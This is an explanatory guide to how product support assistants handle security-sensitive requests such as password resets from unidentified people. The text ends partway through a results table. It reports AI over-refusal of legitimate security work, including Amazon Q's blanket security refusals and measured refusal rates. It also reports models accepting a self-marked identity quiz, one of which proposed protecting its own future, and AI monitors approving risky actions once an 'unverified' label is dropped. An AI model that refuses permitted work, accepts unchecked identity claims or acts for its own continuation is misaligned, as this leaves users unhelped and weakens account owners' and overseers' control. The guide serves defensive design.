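# How Product Support Assistants Should Handle Security-Sensitive Questions from People They Cannot Identify

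## Support assistants, the people who ask, and the two ways to go wrong

A support assistant is an AI system that a vendor offers its customers to answer questions about the vendor's own products and accounts, and sometimes to act on them. Most people encounter one as a chat box on a website or inside a piece of software. The questions are mostly routine, such as where to find a setting or what an error means, and a bad answer wastes someone's afternoon. A smaller number are security-sensitive requests, meaning that the answer or the action could help someone gain, keep or weaken control of a product or account. The obvious example is a request to reset the password of an administrator, a person the customer has authorised to control a product or account. Such requests often reach the vendor as a line or two of typed text from someone it cannot see.

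A support assistant consists of a language model, a store of documents and, in many products, a set of tools. The model, which is software trained on large amounts of text, writes the replies. Its training does not reliably cover one vendor's manuals, so the system has to supply them. Duo Labs' *Building a Trustworthy AI Assistant Experience in Security*, written by engineers at Duo, a sign-in security company owned by Cisco, describes the method. Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts the documentation into chunks, and a neural network turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Chunks with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the same network converts it too, and the system pastes the closest chunks into the model's input next to the question.

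A tool is a function the assistant can call to read data or change something in another system. The model receives the question together with a description of each tool and the inputs it needs, and it can then output a request to use one. It cannot run anything itself. Ordinary code around the model receives the request, runs the function and returns the result, and the cycle may repeat before a final reply appears. Duo Labs put weight on this split, rightly, because that ordinary code can apply the same security controls as any other part of the product, whatever the model has written. An assistant with no tool for resetting passwords cannot reset one, however good the story it hears. (It can still produce a sentence announcing that it has, which is a different problem.)

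### Three places to put one

The same parts can sit in very different places, and the places differ in how much the vendor already knows about the person typing.

A support assistant on a public help page has almost no information about the person asking. Netlify, a web-hosting company, builds its Ask Netlify assistant into the search bar of its documentation site. The system sends each question, along with passages from the documentation, blog and support guides, to a model run by OpenAI. Netlify warns that the assistant cannot give information about a particular account, even to someone who shares a site or project ID. If a visitor logs in, Netlify records their user ID with the question to improve its documentation but does not pass the ID to OpenAI, so the model receives no user ID whether or not the visitor logs in. Netlify lists login trouble, account transfers, billing and fraud as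 matters for human staff.

On a signed-in support portal, the vendor knows which account a question comes from. Cisco, the network-equipment maker, runs one for customers who have support cases open with its engineers. The assistant can report on a case, a known bug or a hardware return, and it can also raise a case's severity, escalate it to a manager or close it. According to Cisco (2025), the person's Cisco.com user ID determines which of this data they can reach, and they see a case only if their profile carries the service contract behind it. Being on the case's email copy list is not enough. The vendor therefore has an account, a contract and a history to go on, but these are weak evidence about the person's job. A contract on someone's profile links them to a firm that buys support, but it doesn't show whether the firm put them in charge of its network.

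The third place is the product's own administration console, where the person has already signed in with some power over the product. Duo's assistant, in the Duo Admin Panel, can search sign-in logs to work out why a colleague could not get in. Every administrator can open it, but Duo limits what it retrieves to the data that the administrator's role permits, and it cannot currently change anything. *Agent Lee*, the dashboard assistant from the web-infrastructure company Cloudflare, can create, update and delete settings, but only after showing the user the exact change and getting approval. It works within one authenticated account and does not replace human support for account recovery. Cisco's console assistant for its firewalls can write access rules and draws only on the policies of the customer's own tenant, the customer's walled-off share of the cloud service.

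A person who has lost their password cannot get into the console, and perhaps not into the portal either, so they end up on the public page. As a result, the people with the most urgent identity problems ask for help where the vendor has the least information about them.

### What counts as proof

Security specialists use "authentication" more strictly than most people do, to mean proving who someone is by evidence checked outside the conversation. Under the definition in the *Glossary* that NIST, the US standards agency, publishes with its digital identity guidelines, the person has to show possession and control of something already bound to the account, such as a password, a phone or a security key. A one-time code typed into a chat can authenticate someone only because another system checks it.

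Authorization is the decision about what an identified person may see or do. Authenticated people often lack authorization for a particular action, as when a new receptionist can log in but isn't allowed to change the firewall.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password. NIST requires the proofs to be of different types, chosen from something you know, something you have and something you are, so two passwords do not qualify. Account recovery restores access for someone who has lost their password or second factor. It is harder than MFA because it has to work for someone who lacks the evidence that authentication normally relies on.

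Social engineering means getting access by deceiving a person or an assistant instead of breaking a technical defence. NIST's definition mentions only deceiving individuals, but once a vendor lets software reset passwords, attackers have reason to deceive the software too. Human help desks have the longer record of being deceived. The FBI and CISA (2025), the US federal police and cybersecurity agencies, warned with foreign partners that impostors had posed as employees and got staff to reset passwords and move MFA to a device the impostor controlled. The staff had no proof of identity beyond what the caller told them. An unverified claim is anything a person says about who they are or what they may do that no outside system has checked.

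### Why the wording settles so little

A rightful administrator who is locked out might type "I have lost the administrator password." An attacker types the same thing, because it is the natural way to ask and an attacker has every reason to sound ordinary. Both want control of the product, but only the administrator has been given that authority by the customer, and the sentence doesn't show which of them wrote it.

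General-purpose AI companies have run into the same problem in security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone patching a program or someone preparing to break into it. The company conceded that restrictions meant to prevent harm had created friction for good-faith work, and it responded by piloting a scheme that grants access based on identity and trust.

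*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured that friction using 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a legitimate defender, but the three models in the study still refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Among the types of task, they most often refused system hardening (closing off weaknesses before anyone uses them), at 43.8%.

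These rates are not a reliable forecast for a support assistant today, because the models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, the researchers counted vague answers as refusals, and students under live attack write differently from office managers. The difference between models is more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%, so how often a legitimate person gets turned away depends heavily on which model the vendor picks. Campbell and colleagues also found that they could predict refusals fairly well from a prompt's overall meaning, but barely better than chance from its keywords and statements of authority. They interpret this to mean that the models had learned to recognize a broad class of harmful-looking requests that includes legitimate defenders' questions.

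Researchers disagree about the remedy. Campbell and colleagues want systems to judge intent better, partly by considering more of the conversation. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose weighing how much an answer's technical content would help attack and defence, regardless of the user's stated purpose. For product support the second approach looks more promising, because a one-line question gives almost no evidence of intent. But it can't settle cases where the same help would be right for one person and disastrous for another, because the content doesn't show which person is asking.

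### Wrongful help and false refusal

A vendor can mishandle security-sensitive questions in two ways. Wrongful help is giving an attacker an answer or action that aids the attack. False refusal is denying a legitimate person help they should have received.

Wrongful help mostly harms someone who is not in the conversation. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) acknowledged that when an AI-assisted Instagram recovery tool sent password-reset links to strangers that year, account holders' private messages and contact details were exposed. The harm then spreads to people around the victim. In *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts* (March 2024), 41 state attorneys general described intruders on Facebook and Instagram charging thousands of dollars to stored credit cards and posing as friends in need of money.

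False refusal harms the person asking. The same letter quotes users who could not get back into their accounts. One, whose business pages an intruder had used to run advertisements, sent in identification and a completed form and heard nothing. Another had spent two years writing, phoning and filing appeals over an account 15 years old. In several of the complaints, the owner is harmed first by the intruder and again by the failed recovery process. Some of the burden also falls on the public. The New York attorney general's office alone received 73 takeover complaints about Meta's platforms in 2019 and 783 in 2023, and the state attorneys general told Meta that they "refuse to operate as the customer service representatives of your company". Complaint counts are a loose measure of takeovers, since people also complain more once they know where to write, but they are a fairly direct measure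 of how much of the vendor's support work falls to public offices.

Refusing to answer security questions can put people at risk, not just annoy them. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon's announcement of its annual breach study, reports that software flaws now start 31% of breaches, more than any other entry point, and that AI has shortened the time attackers need to exploit them from months to hours. If an assistant won't tell an administrator whether their product has a newly announced flaw, the product may stay exposed for days.

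Suppose a fraction *p* of the people who send a given request are attackers, wrongful help does harm *W*, and a false refusal does harm *R*. Helping everyone does an average harm of *pW* per request and refusing everyone does (1 − *p*)*R*, so helping is better when *pW* is smaller. To use invented figures, suppose one asker in a thousand is an attacker and wrongful help does 5,000 times the harm of a false refusal. If a false refusal does 1 unit of harm, helping does an average of 5 units per request and refusing does about 1. The vendor should therefore refuse, although this turns away 999 honest people for every attacker it stops. When attackers and honest people send identical text, making the assistant stricter or looser only moves it between these two bad policies. Evidence from outside the conversation changes *p*. If an identity check reduces attackers to one in a million among those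 who pass, helping them does an average of 0.005 units of harm, and the dilemma mostly disappears except for honest people who cannot pass the check.

Vendors also notice false refusals more easily than wrongful help. Someone who is wrongly refused is likely to be annoyed and complain, whereas wrongful help is recorded as a resolved request until the real owner contacts the vendor.

### A firewall maker and four requests

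An invented company makes the rest concrete. It sells firewalls to small offices, a firewall being the device that decides which traffic may pass between an office's network and the internet. Each customer has two things worth stealing control of. One is the firewall, which has an administrator password. The other is the customer's online account with the company, which holds licences and support cases and has a recovery email, the address that receives the link when someone needs to reset the account's password. The company runs its assistant on its public help page, in its customer portal and in the firewall's console. Four requests come in:

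- (A) How do I turn on MFA for administrators?
- (B) Is my version affected by the flaw announced this week?
- (C) I have lost the administrator password; how do I get back in?
- (D) Please change the recovery email on our company's account.

The office manager of a dental practice and someone trying to get into the practice's network could send the same four requests, word for word. The attacker seems to gain nothing from A, while a manager who gets no answer may leave MFA off. An answer to B is useful to both, though the manager needs it sooner. Vendors do answer it, and Cisco lists checking whether a bug affects a customer's equipment among its portal assistant's functions. The wording of C doesn't show who is asking, and it will often come through the public page. D asks for a change, while the others ask for information. If the change is made, whoever owns the new address will receive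 the next reset link.

The builder should first sort requests like these by what an answer would change, then decide how far to rely on what people say about themselves. The next step is to set up the measures that depend on proof: more help for people who have signed in, checks outside the conversation before an account changes, and a way for a locked-out administrator to regain access. Limits on what the assistant can look up and say apply to all of these. Finally, the builder should test for both errors and keep testing after launch.

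## Sorting requests by what an answer would change

Builders can judge in advance what effect a correct answer would have. They can assess most of that effect by asking what an attacker would gain beyond what anyone can already look up, and how a delay would harm a legitimate administrator. The wording of a request reveals little about who sent it, and its subject is no better a guide, since "security" covers both turning a protection on and turning it off.

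For the firewall maker, those questions separate five classes of request.

Published facts are anything a stranger could read without logging in, such as the contents of the manual or of the advisory that announces a flaw. Giving one to an attacker saves them a few minutes of searching, but making an administrator wait for it may do much more harm, because attackers now start using new flaws within hours.

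Guidance that strengthens protection, such as how to turn on MFA or install an update, is of almost no use to an attacker. An intruder who already controls an account might turn on MFA to shut the owner out, but they would hardly need help finding the setting in the menu. A refusal may leave the protection off permanently, because a busy office manager may not ask again.

Guidance that weakens protection or restores access includes how to switch off MFA, open the firewall to remote management or reset a lost password. Legitimate administrators sometimes need this guidance, for instance when someone's phone breaks. How much it helps an attacker depends mostly on the procedure it describes. If a password reset requires holding down a button on the firewall, an attacker in another country can't use the instructions, but if it works for anyone who can reach the login page, the instructions may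 be all they need.

Facts about one customer's account include which version its firewall runs, who its administrators are and which address receives its reset links. None of this is public, so any of it helps an attacker. Even confirming that an address has an account helps someone who plans to pose as the account's owner. A delay usually does the real customer little harm, because they can sign in and find the information themselves.

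Some requests would change who controls an account, such as replacing the recovery email, adding an administrator or removing someone's second factor. An attacker who obtains one of these changes still benefits from it after the conversation ends and can use it to lock out the owner. A legitimate administrator can generally wait an hour for such a change, unless they are locked out themselves.

### Placing the four requests

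Request A (how to turn on MFA) falls under strengthening guidance, and request D (change the recovery email) falls under change of control. B and C are harder to classify because each has two possible answers in different classes.

B asks whether "my version" has this week's flaw. The assistant can list the affected versions and explain where the firewall displays its version number, both of which are published facts. Or it can look up the customer's firewall and report that it is exposed, which is a fact about one account and one of the most useful facts an attacker could get. C asks how to get back in after losing the administrator password. Explaining the documented reset is guidance that restores access, while unlocking the firewall from the vendor's side is a change of control.

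So the builder should sort the possible responses and not only the questions. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a similar system for general-purpose chatbots. It classifies the model's output, checks whether the user holds the credential for that category, and if not, tells the user which check would unlock it. The proposal is untested, and its main example is knowledge about pathogens. But the advantage carries over to product support, where the assistant can give the harmless answer immediately and hold back only the part that requires verification. Someone who sends B through the public page gets the list of versions, along with an invitation to sign in for more.

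Much of the sorting needs no judgement from the model. The assistant can look up a private fact or change an account only by calling a tool, so the builder can assign each tool a class in advance, and ordinary code can enforce it whatever the conversation contains. The model, or a separate classifier that checks its replies, has to distinguish only between the classes of request that can be answered with text alone. That job is error-prone. Wybitul notes that a classifier is sometimes less capable than the model it monitors, because it has to run quickly, and that attackers can exploit the gap. But mistaking one kind of explanation for another does limited damage if the vendor has designed its reset procedures sensibly.

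Linder and colleagues rate requests by technical content, so explaining a step and carrying it out can receive the same label. They list this distinction as a possible extension, noting that an organisation might permit assistance and prohibit execution. For a support assistant, it is probably the most useful distinction to make, and also the easiest, since the assistant explains in text and acts through tool calls.

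### The decision rule

The earlier comparison weighed the harm of wrongly helping an attacker against the harm of wrongly refusing a legitimate user. The first harm depends on how much the answer improves the attacker's chances and how bad a successful attack would be, and both differ greatly between classes of request. Assessing them separately gives builders a rule they can apply to each response.

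With *p* still the chance that the asker is an attacker, let *b* be the benefit of the answer to a legitimate asker, *u* the added chance of a successful attack if the attacker gets the answer, and *L* the loss if the attack succeeds. Helping produces an expected benefit of (1 − *p*)*b* and an expected loss of *puL*. The assistant should help if

(1 − *p*)*b* > *puL*.

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *b* > *p*(*b* + *uL*), and therefore

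*p* < *b* / (*b* + *uL*).

The right-hand side is a threshold, the largest share of askers who can be attackers before helping does more harm than good. When an answer doesn't help an attacker, *u* is zero and the threshold is 1, so the assistant should answer everyone.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one asker in a thousand is an attacker (*p* = 0.001), a good answer is worth 1 unit, and a successful takeover does 5,000 units of harm. Instructions for turning on MFA barely help an attacker, so *u* is 0.0001 for request A. Then *uL* is 0.5 and the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The assistant should answer, because refusing would make sense only if more than about two in three askers were attackers. Changing the recovery email gives a thief most of what they need, so *u* is 0.5 for request D. Then *uL* is 2,500 and the threshold is 1/2,501, or about 0.0004. Since *p*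 is above that, the assistant should not make the change without proof of identity. If proof cuts *p* to 0.00001, well below the threshold, the assistant should make the change.

The other responses fall in between, with more invented values of *u*:

| Response | *u* | Threshold for *p* | At *p* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: explain how to turn on MFA | 0.0001 | 0.67 | answer |
| B: list the affected versions | 0.0005 | 0.29 | answer |
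| C: explain a reset done at the device | 0.001 | 0.17 | answer |
| B: look up one customer's version | 0.3 | 0.0007 | ask for proof |
| C: unlock the firewall remotely | 0.5 | 0.0004 | ask for proof |
| D: change the recovery email | 0.5 | 0.0004 | ask for proof |

At these values of *p*, *b* and *L*, the assistant is right to answer if doing so raises an attacker's chance of success (*u*) by less than about 20 percentage points, which is more permissive than most security teams would accept. If one asker in a hundred is an attacker, the threshold falls to about 2 points.

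The value of *b* should vary between responses instead of staying at 1, and it should measure only what the person loses if the assistant refuses to act immediately. Suppose an administrator is locked out of the firewall on a Monday morning and values getting back in at 20 units. If they can prove who they are and get the same help ten minutes later, a refusal only delays them by ten minutes. If avoiding that delay is worth half a unit, the threshold for unlocking the firewall remotely is 0.0002, so at one attacker in a thousand the assistant should ask for proof. Setting *b* to 20 would raise the threshold to about 0.008, and the vendor would unlock firewalls for anyone who asked. A quicker check makes *b* smaller, so the assistant should ask for proof in more cases.

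Wybitul makes a related argument for adding checks. If a provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, legitimate users lose nothing, since they can decline the check and be refused as before. This argument holds only if the checks keep out nearly all attackers. The checks also don't help legitimate users who cannot pass them, for whom the delay may be indefinite and *b* really is 20.

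### Where the estimates are weakest

All four quantities are hard to measure, but errors matter far more for some responses than for others. For A, the estimated share of askers who are attackers would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 600 to change the answer, while for D a factor of 2.5 is enough. By the same arithmetic, a vendor that believed only one asker in five thousand was an attacker would change recovery emails for anyone who asked.

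The worst problem with *p* is that it depends on the vendor's own policy. A vendor may find very few attackers among last year's requests to change a recovery email, but human agents probably asked for some kind of proof. Once an assistant makes the change without proof, attackers will hear of it and their share of requests will climb, perhaps quickly, because one person with a script can send thousands. The vendor's count also leaves out any attackers it didn't catch. For any response with a large *u*, then, the measured *p* is an underestimate, and the vendor should require proof even if the sum comes out slightly in favour of helping.

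Linder and colleagues point out that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, which makes the loss *L* hard to average. Suppose 99 of 100 takeovers cost 1,000 units each and the other, at a hospital, costs 400,000. The average is about 5,000, but a vendor that reviewed a dozen ordinary cases would probably put it at 1,000. For D, that gives a threshold of 0.002 instead of 0.0004, so the vendor would wrongly decide to act without proof because it had never seen a case like the hospital's.

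Estimating *u* means guessing what the attacker could have done without the assistant. To do this, Linder and colleagues rate how much of an attack an answer performs and how much expertise it contains, because a simple answer may add little to an internet search. The expert raters mostly agreed on how much of an attack an answer performed but sometimes disagreed about expertise, for example over whether extracting data from a certain Windows database takes an apprentice or a practitioner. The researchers also compared two nearly identical questions about making software run automatically, one for Windows and one for a Cisco network device. Older frameworks put both in the same category, but the researchers rated the network device as the riskier target, partly because attacks on such devices are harder to detect. A firewall maker should therefore probably lean towards higher values of *u*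 than a company that sells word processors.

The rule judges each response on its own, so it can miss harm that builds up over several requests. Linder and colleagues concede the same limitation in their framework, since an attacker can break one harmful request into many that look harmless. This matters little for published material, which the attacker could have read anyway, but it matters a great deal for facts about one account. Three small disclosures about the dental practice may together let someone convincingly impersonate its manager, so the builder should estimate *u* for everything the assistant would reveal to one person, not for each item separately.

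The estimate of the benefit *b* may be the easiest to improve. The raters in that study guessed from career experience how often legitimate users make a given request, and the researchers recommend using collected data instead. A vendor can use its own support tickets, which record how often customers ask about lost passwords and how long they waited.

### When Amazon Q declined to discuss security

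A vendor can avoid sorting requests by having its assistant refuse all security questions. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, came close to doing this with Amazon Q, the assistant in the console where customers manage their cloud systems.

In *Amazon Q not providing help*, a question posted on AWS's public forum around 2024, a customer complained that Q was refusing to answer most of their questions, including simple ones. For example, they had asked how to use WAF, AWS's firewall for filtering web traffic, to protect their own files in S3, its storage service. Q replied that it couldn't answer because "my response could contain advice related to security or compliance".

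Two people responded. One suggested adjusting Q's topic controls, but linked to instructions for Amazon Q Business, a separate product. The other, posting for AWS, confirmed that Q behaved this way in the console when asked about security, and gave the rest of the standard message: "As these topics are sensitive, I didn't generate an answer." The message recommended some links or consulting AWS Support. However, according to an edition of AWS's *Amazon Q Developer User Guide* from about the same time, customers on the free support plan could use Q to contact AWS staff about their account or bill but not with a technical question.

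The guide also shows how hard it is to exclude a subject consistently. It excluded questions about a customer's "account security, identity, credentials, or cryptography", but two pages later its sample questions included a request to describe a storage bucket's encryption settings. The chapter on using Q in Slack and Microsoft Teams suggested asking for best practices for securing S3 buckets, which is close to the question that Q refused in the console.

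AWS now documents a chat feature that answers more sensitive questions than the one Q once refused. In June 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, AWS previewed a service that finds weaknesses in a customer's network settings, and Amazon presented Q as a way to get guidance on them by conversation. The sample questions in AWS's *Chatting about your network security* include whether any of the customer's resources lack WAF protection, and the answers come with instructions for fixing the problem. Another AWS sample prompt is a question about which of a customer's servers are open to the whole internet. These questions are more sensitive because the answers are facts about one customer's weak points. The feature works only for signed-in people with the right permissions, after the customer has switched on the scanning service and run a scan. AWS has since moved the console chat into a product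 called the AWS assistant.

The old refusal also mentioned compliance, which now has a separate assistant. AWS (2026) announced in July that Assurance Assistant would answer security and compliance questions about AWS's services, citing its audit reports and certifications. It covers AWS's own controls but not how customers set up their side.

There is a good case for what AWS did at first. Q was new, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in late 2023 that employees were raising problems with the preview version. An internal document, quoted from that reporting in MSPoweruser's *Amazon's new AI chatbot Amazon Q leaks confidential data*, warned that outdated security advice from Q might endanger customers' accounts. Amazon answered that such feedback was standard practice and that it had identified no security issue as a result. But the risk is real for any assistant of this kind.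 A customer who follows bad firewall advice may believe for months that they are protected, and they have more reason to believe it because the advice came from the vendor.

A blanket refusal can be right for a while if an assistant's error rate is high or unknown. If we ignore attackers and assume (with invented numbers again) that a correct security answer does 1 unit of good and a wrong one does 50 units of harm, answering does more good than harm only if fewer than one answer in 51, or about 2%, is wrong. An assistant that gets one security question in twenty wrong should therefore refuse them, and one that gets one in two hundred wrong should answer.

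Refusing is a poor permanent policy, though. The sum above assumes that a customer who gets no answer stops looking, but in practice they will search the web, guess, or ask another chatbot that knows less about the product. If those sources are wrong more often than the assistant, refusing makes things worse. The refusal also covered guidance on strengthening security, where the risk of helping an attacker is smallest. Linder and colleagues criticise broad topic bans because they over-restrict legitimate defenders. The remedy for wrong answers is to make answers easier to check, by drawing them from current documentation and linking to the page. Q already listed its sources under each answer, and Assurance Assistant now does much the same with citations.

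### Withholding what is already published

Some vendors may also worry about published facts. If an assistant can explain every security feature of a product in seconds, they may think it should withhold parts of the manual, or that the manual shouldn't be public.

A dispute in Britain in 2026 tested a similar idea. NHS England, which runs England's public health service, told its teams to make their public source code private by 11 May. In a memo quoted by Neowin, it cited AI models capable of "large-scale code ingestion, inference, and reasoning". The month before, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company restricted access to it. OECD's *NHS England Restricts Open-Source Code Access Over AI Vulnerability Fears* (2026) records the decision as a precaution, with no harm reported.

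Eden (2026) objected in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* that the code was already public. Eden had helped ensure that every repository was backed up, and the licences allow anyone to republish them. Willison (2026), in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, quotes guidance issued days after the deadline by the UK's Government Digital Service, which recommends keeping code open by default because closing everything adds cost and can reduce reuse and scrutiny.

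NHS England had a point about scrutiny, because making code public doesn't guarantee that a friendly reader will find a flaw first. According to Neowin, Mythos found a flaw that had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, whose code is open to anyone. But Mythos also found flaws in every major operating system, including some with closed code, so secrecy did little to prevent their discovery.

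Keeping product manuals secret is harder to justify than keeping code secret. Code can contain flaws that nobody has noticed, and NHS England feared that a model would find such flaws. A manual mostly describes how a product is meant to work, and attackers who specialise in firewalls have presumably read it. Withdrawing a manual that has already been public mainly keeps it from customers who never saved a copy.

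The better argument for holding back is that the assistant saves an attacker the work of finding the right page and can combine passages from several documents into a procedure that no single page contains. That raises *u*, mostly for attackers with little skill. But the same convenience helps the dental practice's office manager, who is less likely than the attacker to get through a 400-page manual and has a stronger claim to the help. When the answer is on one public page, *u* rises very little and the thresholds in the table barely change. When the assistant would have to assemble a way into a locked firewall from several documents, the builder should set *u* for the assembled procedure, and may well decide to have the assistant link to the official recovery page instead.

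If a published page is enough for a stranger to take over a customer's firewall, hiding the page from the assistant achieves little, because the stranger can still read it. The vendor needs to change the procedure the page describes.

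## What a person's claims about themselves prove

The decision rule compares *p*, the share of askers who are attackers, with a threshold that depends on the response. So far, *p* has covered everyone who sends a given request. But people usually add claims about themselves or their situation, such as that they are the administrator, or that the owner is on holiday and the practice opens in ten minutes. There is a standard way to work out how far such claims should change *p*.

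### Bayes' rule and "I am the administrator"

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare two possibilities directly. If one asker in a thousand is an attacker, the odds that any given asker is legitimate are 999 to 1. The rule multiplies those odds by a fraction:

odds after = odds before × (chance a legitimate asker produces the evidence ÷ chance an attacker produces it)

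Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. If both kinds of people would produce the evidence equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however convincing the evidence sounds.

Suppose 60% of administrators who ask for help say they are the administrator, and 90% of attackers do. These figures are invented, as are all the others in the worked examples below. Administrators often don't mention their role because it seems obvious, while attackers have thought about how they will come across. The ratio is 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds, so the odds that the asker is an administrator fall from 999 to 1 to 666 to 1, and *p* rises from 0.001 to about 0.0015. The claim makes the asker slightly more likely to be an attacker, but the change is too small to act on.

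Those percentages are debatable. If 95% of administrators make the claim and only 70% of attackers do, the odds improve to about 1,356 to 1 and *p* falls to 0.0007, which is still above the 0.0004 threshold for changing a recovery email. Getting below that threshold would take a ratio of about 2.5, meaning attackers would have to make the claim less than 40% as often as administrators do. The claim takes almost no effort to type, so it's hard to see why attackers would make it that rarely.

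Now suppose the assistant sends the person to a sign-in page, where 99% of administrators and 1% of attackers can present the right credential. The ratio is 99, so for a person who passes, the odds become 98,901 to 1 and *p* falls to about 0.00001. That is low enough, by a wide margin, for the vendor to change the recovery email. The check is strong mainly because so few attackers can pass it. If only half of administrators could pass, *p* would still fall to 0.00002 for a person who did, but if 10% of attackers could pass, it would fall only to 0.0001.

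A person who fails the check is still probably legitimate. An administrator fails 1% of the time and an attacker 99% of the time, so a failure lowers the odds that the person is legitimate from 999:1 to about 10:1. With *p* at 0.09, the assistant should refuse to change the recovery email. But by the thresholds worked out earlier, it should still explain how to turn on MFA, which versions have this week's flaw, and how to do a reset at the device. If it treated a failed sign-in as proof of bad intent and stopped helping altogether, it would mostly be turning away people who forgot a password.

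People also give several details at once, such as the owner's name, a licence number and the month of purchase. Multiplying their ratios is valid only if the details are independent, and here they aren't, because an attacker who has read one stolen invoice has all three. If each detail is ten times as likely to come from an administrator, the three together still give a ratio of only about 10, and odds of roughly 9,990 to 1. Multiplying the ratios would give 1,000 and odds of 999,000 to 1, which are about a hundred times too high.

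### Signals that work until attackers hear about them

Someone reading the chat might go by softer evidence than a stated role, such as whether the person uses the right technical terms, whether they sound rushed or calm, or where their connection seems to come from. This evidence can be useful at first. Suppose 30% of administrators name the firewall's menus correctly and only 10% of attackers do. The ratio is 3, the odds rise to 2,997 to 1, and *p* falls to about 0.0003, which is just low enough for the vendor to change a recovery email because the person named the menus correctly.

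Attackers then find out that naming the menus correctly gets requests approved. They don't need a leak, since they can send the same request in several styles and see which one works, and an assistant that answers thousands of people by the same policy is easy to test. Once 90% of attackers name the menus correctly, the ratio is one-third and *p* is about 0.003, a third of what it would be without this evidence. A vendor that hasn't noticed is now changing recovery emails for nine in ten attackers and three in ten administrators.

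Tone is as easy to imitate as vocabulary, because any chatbot can write like a stressed office manager. Apparent location is not much safer, since attackers can route a connection through the victim's region. Unlike these signals, a password or security key still protects an account when attackers know that the site checks for it. A builder can therefore test a proposed signal by imagining that the company describes the check on its help page. If attackers could then produce the signal within hours, it shouldn't unlock anything.

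Relying on soft signals also disadvantages some honest people more than others. The manager of the dental practice probably doesn't know the names of the firewall's menus, and someone writing in their second language may sound stilted.

The argument for using these signals to ask for more proof than usual, rather than less, is stronger. If attackers learn to avoid a suspicious sign, the vendor loses some detection but hasn't given attackers anything. Honest people who happen to show the sign will face extra checks, so the vendor needs to keep those checks quick.

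### A quiz that the assistant marks itself

A model that can explain all this may still fail to apply it. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, September 2026) tested five chat models: ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2. The experimenters first claimed to have helped build each model and asked whether it could confirm this from the conversation alone. None of the five accepted the claim. The four used through company websites explained, in similar terms, that they had no employee records or credentials to check against.

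The experimenters then asked each model to write questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user, and to give a verdict after reading the answers. Claude declined to write such a test because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT asked its questions but treated the result as a measure of knowledge, and concluded that it could not verify the person. Qwen and Mistral each wrote ten questions, marked the replies and declared the person verified. Qwen then welcomed the experimenter back to the team. Llama reached the same conclusion in looser language and proposed working with the experimenter to protect its future.

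The answers were prepared outside the model under test, from public documentation and general engineering knowledge, so the experiment shows directly that an outsider could pass. A developer and a well-read stranger both do well on the quiz, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Harder questions don't help much, because the model still has nothing to compare the answers with. Abbas and Xu attribute the failure to having the same model set the test, decide what counted as a good answer and rule on identity.

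The verdicts did not gain the experimenters any extra access. When they asked Qwen and Mistral what the new status allowed, both answered that it changed neither their permissions nor what they would disclose. Llama, which ran on the experimenters' own Windows computer, began to describe settings and server equipment that it claimed to see directly, though some of the description didn't match that computer. It still refused to give server names or keys. These results are only partly reassuring, because the evidence for Qwen and Mistral is mostly what they said about themselves, and neither was connected to a tool that could do damage.

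The study is also very small. Abbas and Xu report one staged conversation per model, and a model that falls for the quiz half the time has an even chance of passing a single try. The results for ChatGPT and Claude are therefore weak evidence that those models are reliable, though the three failures do show that the mistake happens. Llama 3.2 is also much older than the other models. Support assistants routinely receive claims like "I run this firewall" and may accept them more readily than "I built you", which is an odder claim.

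The same mistake could easily occur in product support, where asking a few security questions seems like good practice. Suppose the firewall maker's assistant asks a visitor which model the practice owns and roughly when it was installed, and judges that the answers sound right. Unless a separate system checks the answers against the customer's record, the assistant has only established that the visitor can describe a plausible firewall. Even a real check is fairly weak, since an attacker who has done some research may know the answers too. Abbas and Xu recommend that the application store each identity with a note of who vouched for it, how strongly and until when, in fields that the model's text cannot create or upgrade.

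### How a claim loses its "unverified" label

That recommendation matters because assistants often summarize long chats for human agents or hand cases to another model that approves the action. Suppose someone on the public help page types that they are the dental practice's administrator and wants a new recovery email. The summary may read "Administrator requests change of recovery email." No one lied or broke in, but the summary presents a stranger's unverified claim to the next reader as fact.

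Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, also from September, measured how this affects a monitor, a model that approves or refuses actions proposed by another model. Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be fine with real authorization and wrong without it, such as turning off MFA on an account because an overnight job keeps failing, and 16 harmless actions for comparison. Each monitor saw every action four times, each time with a different note. One note didn't mention authorization, another stated that the action was authorized but marked this as another program's unverified assertion, a third simply stated that the action was authorized, and the last described the authorization as verified. The action and the claim stayed the same, so any difference in approval came from the framing.

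Hu tested nine open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, and two hosted ones. Six of them show the range of results for the risky actions:

| Monitor | No claim | Claim marked unverified | Same claim, mark removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (hosted) | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini (hosted) | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% |
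| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |

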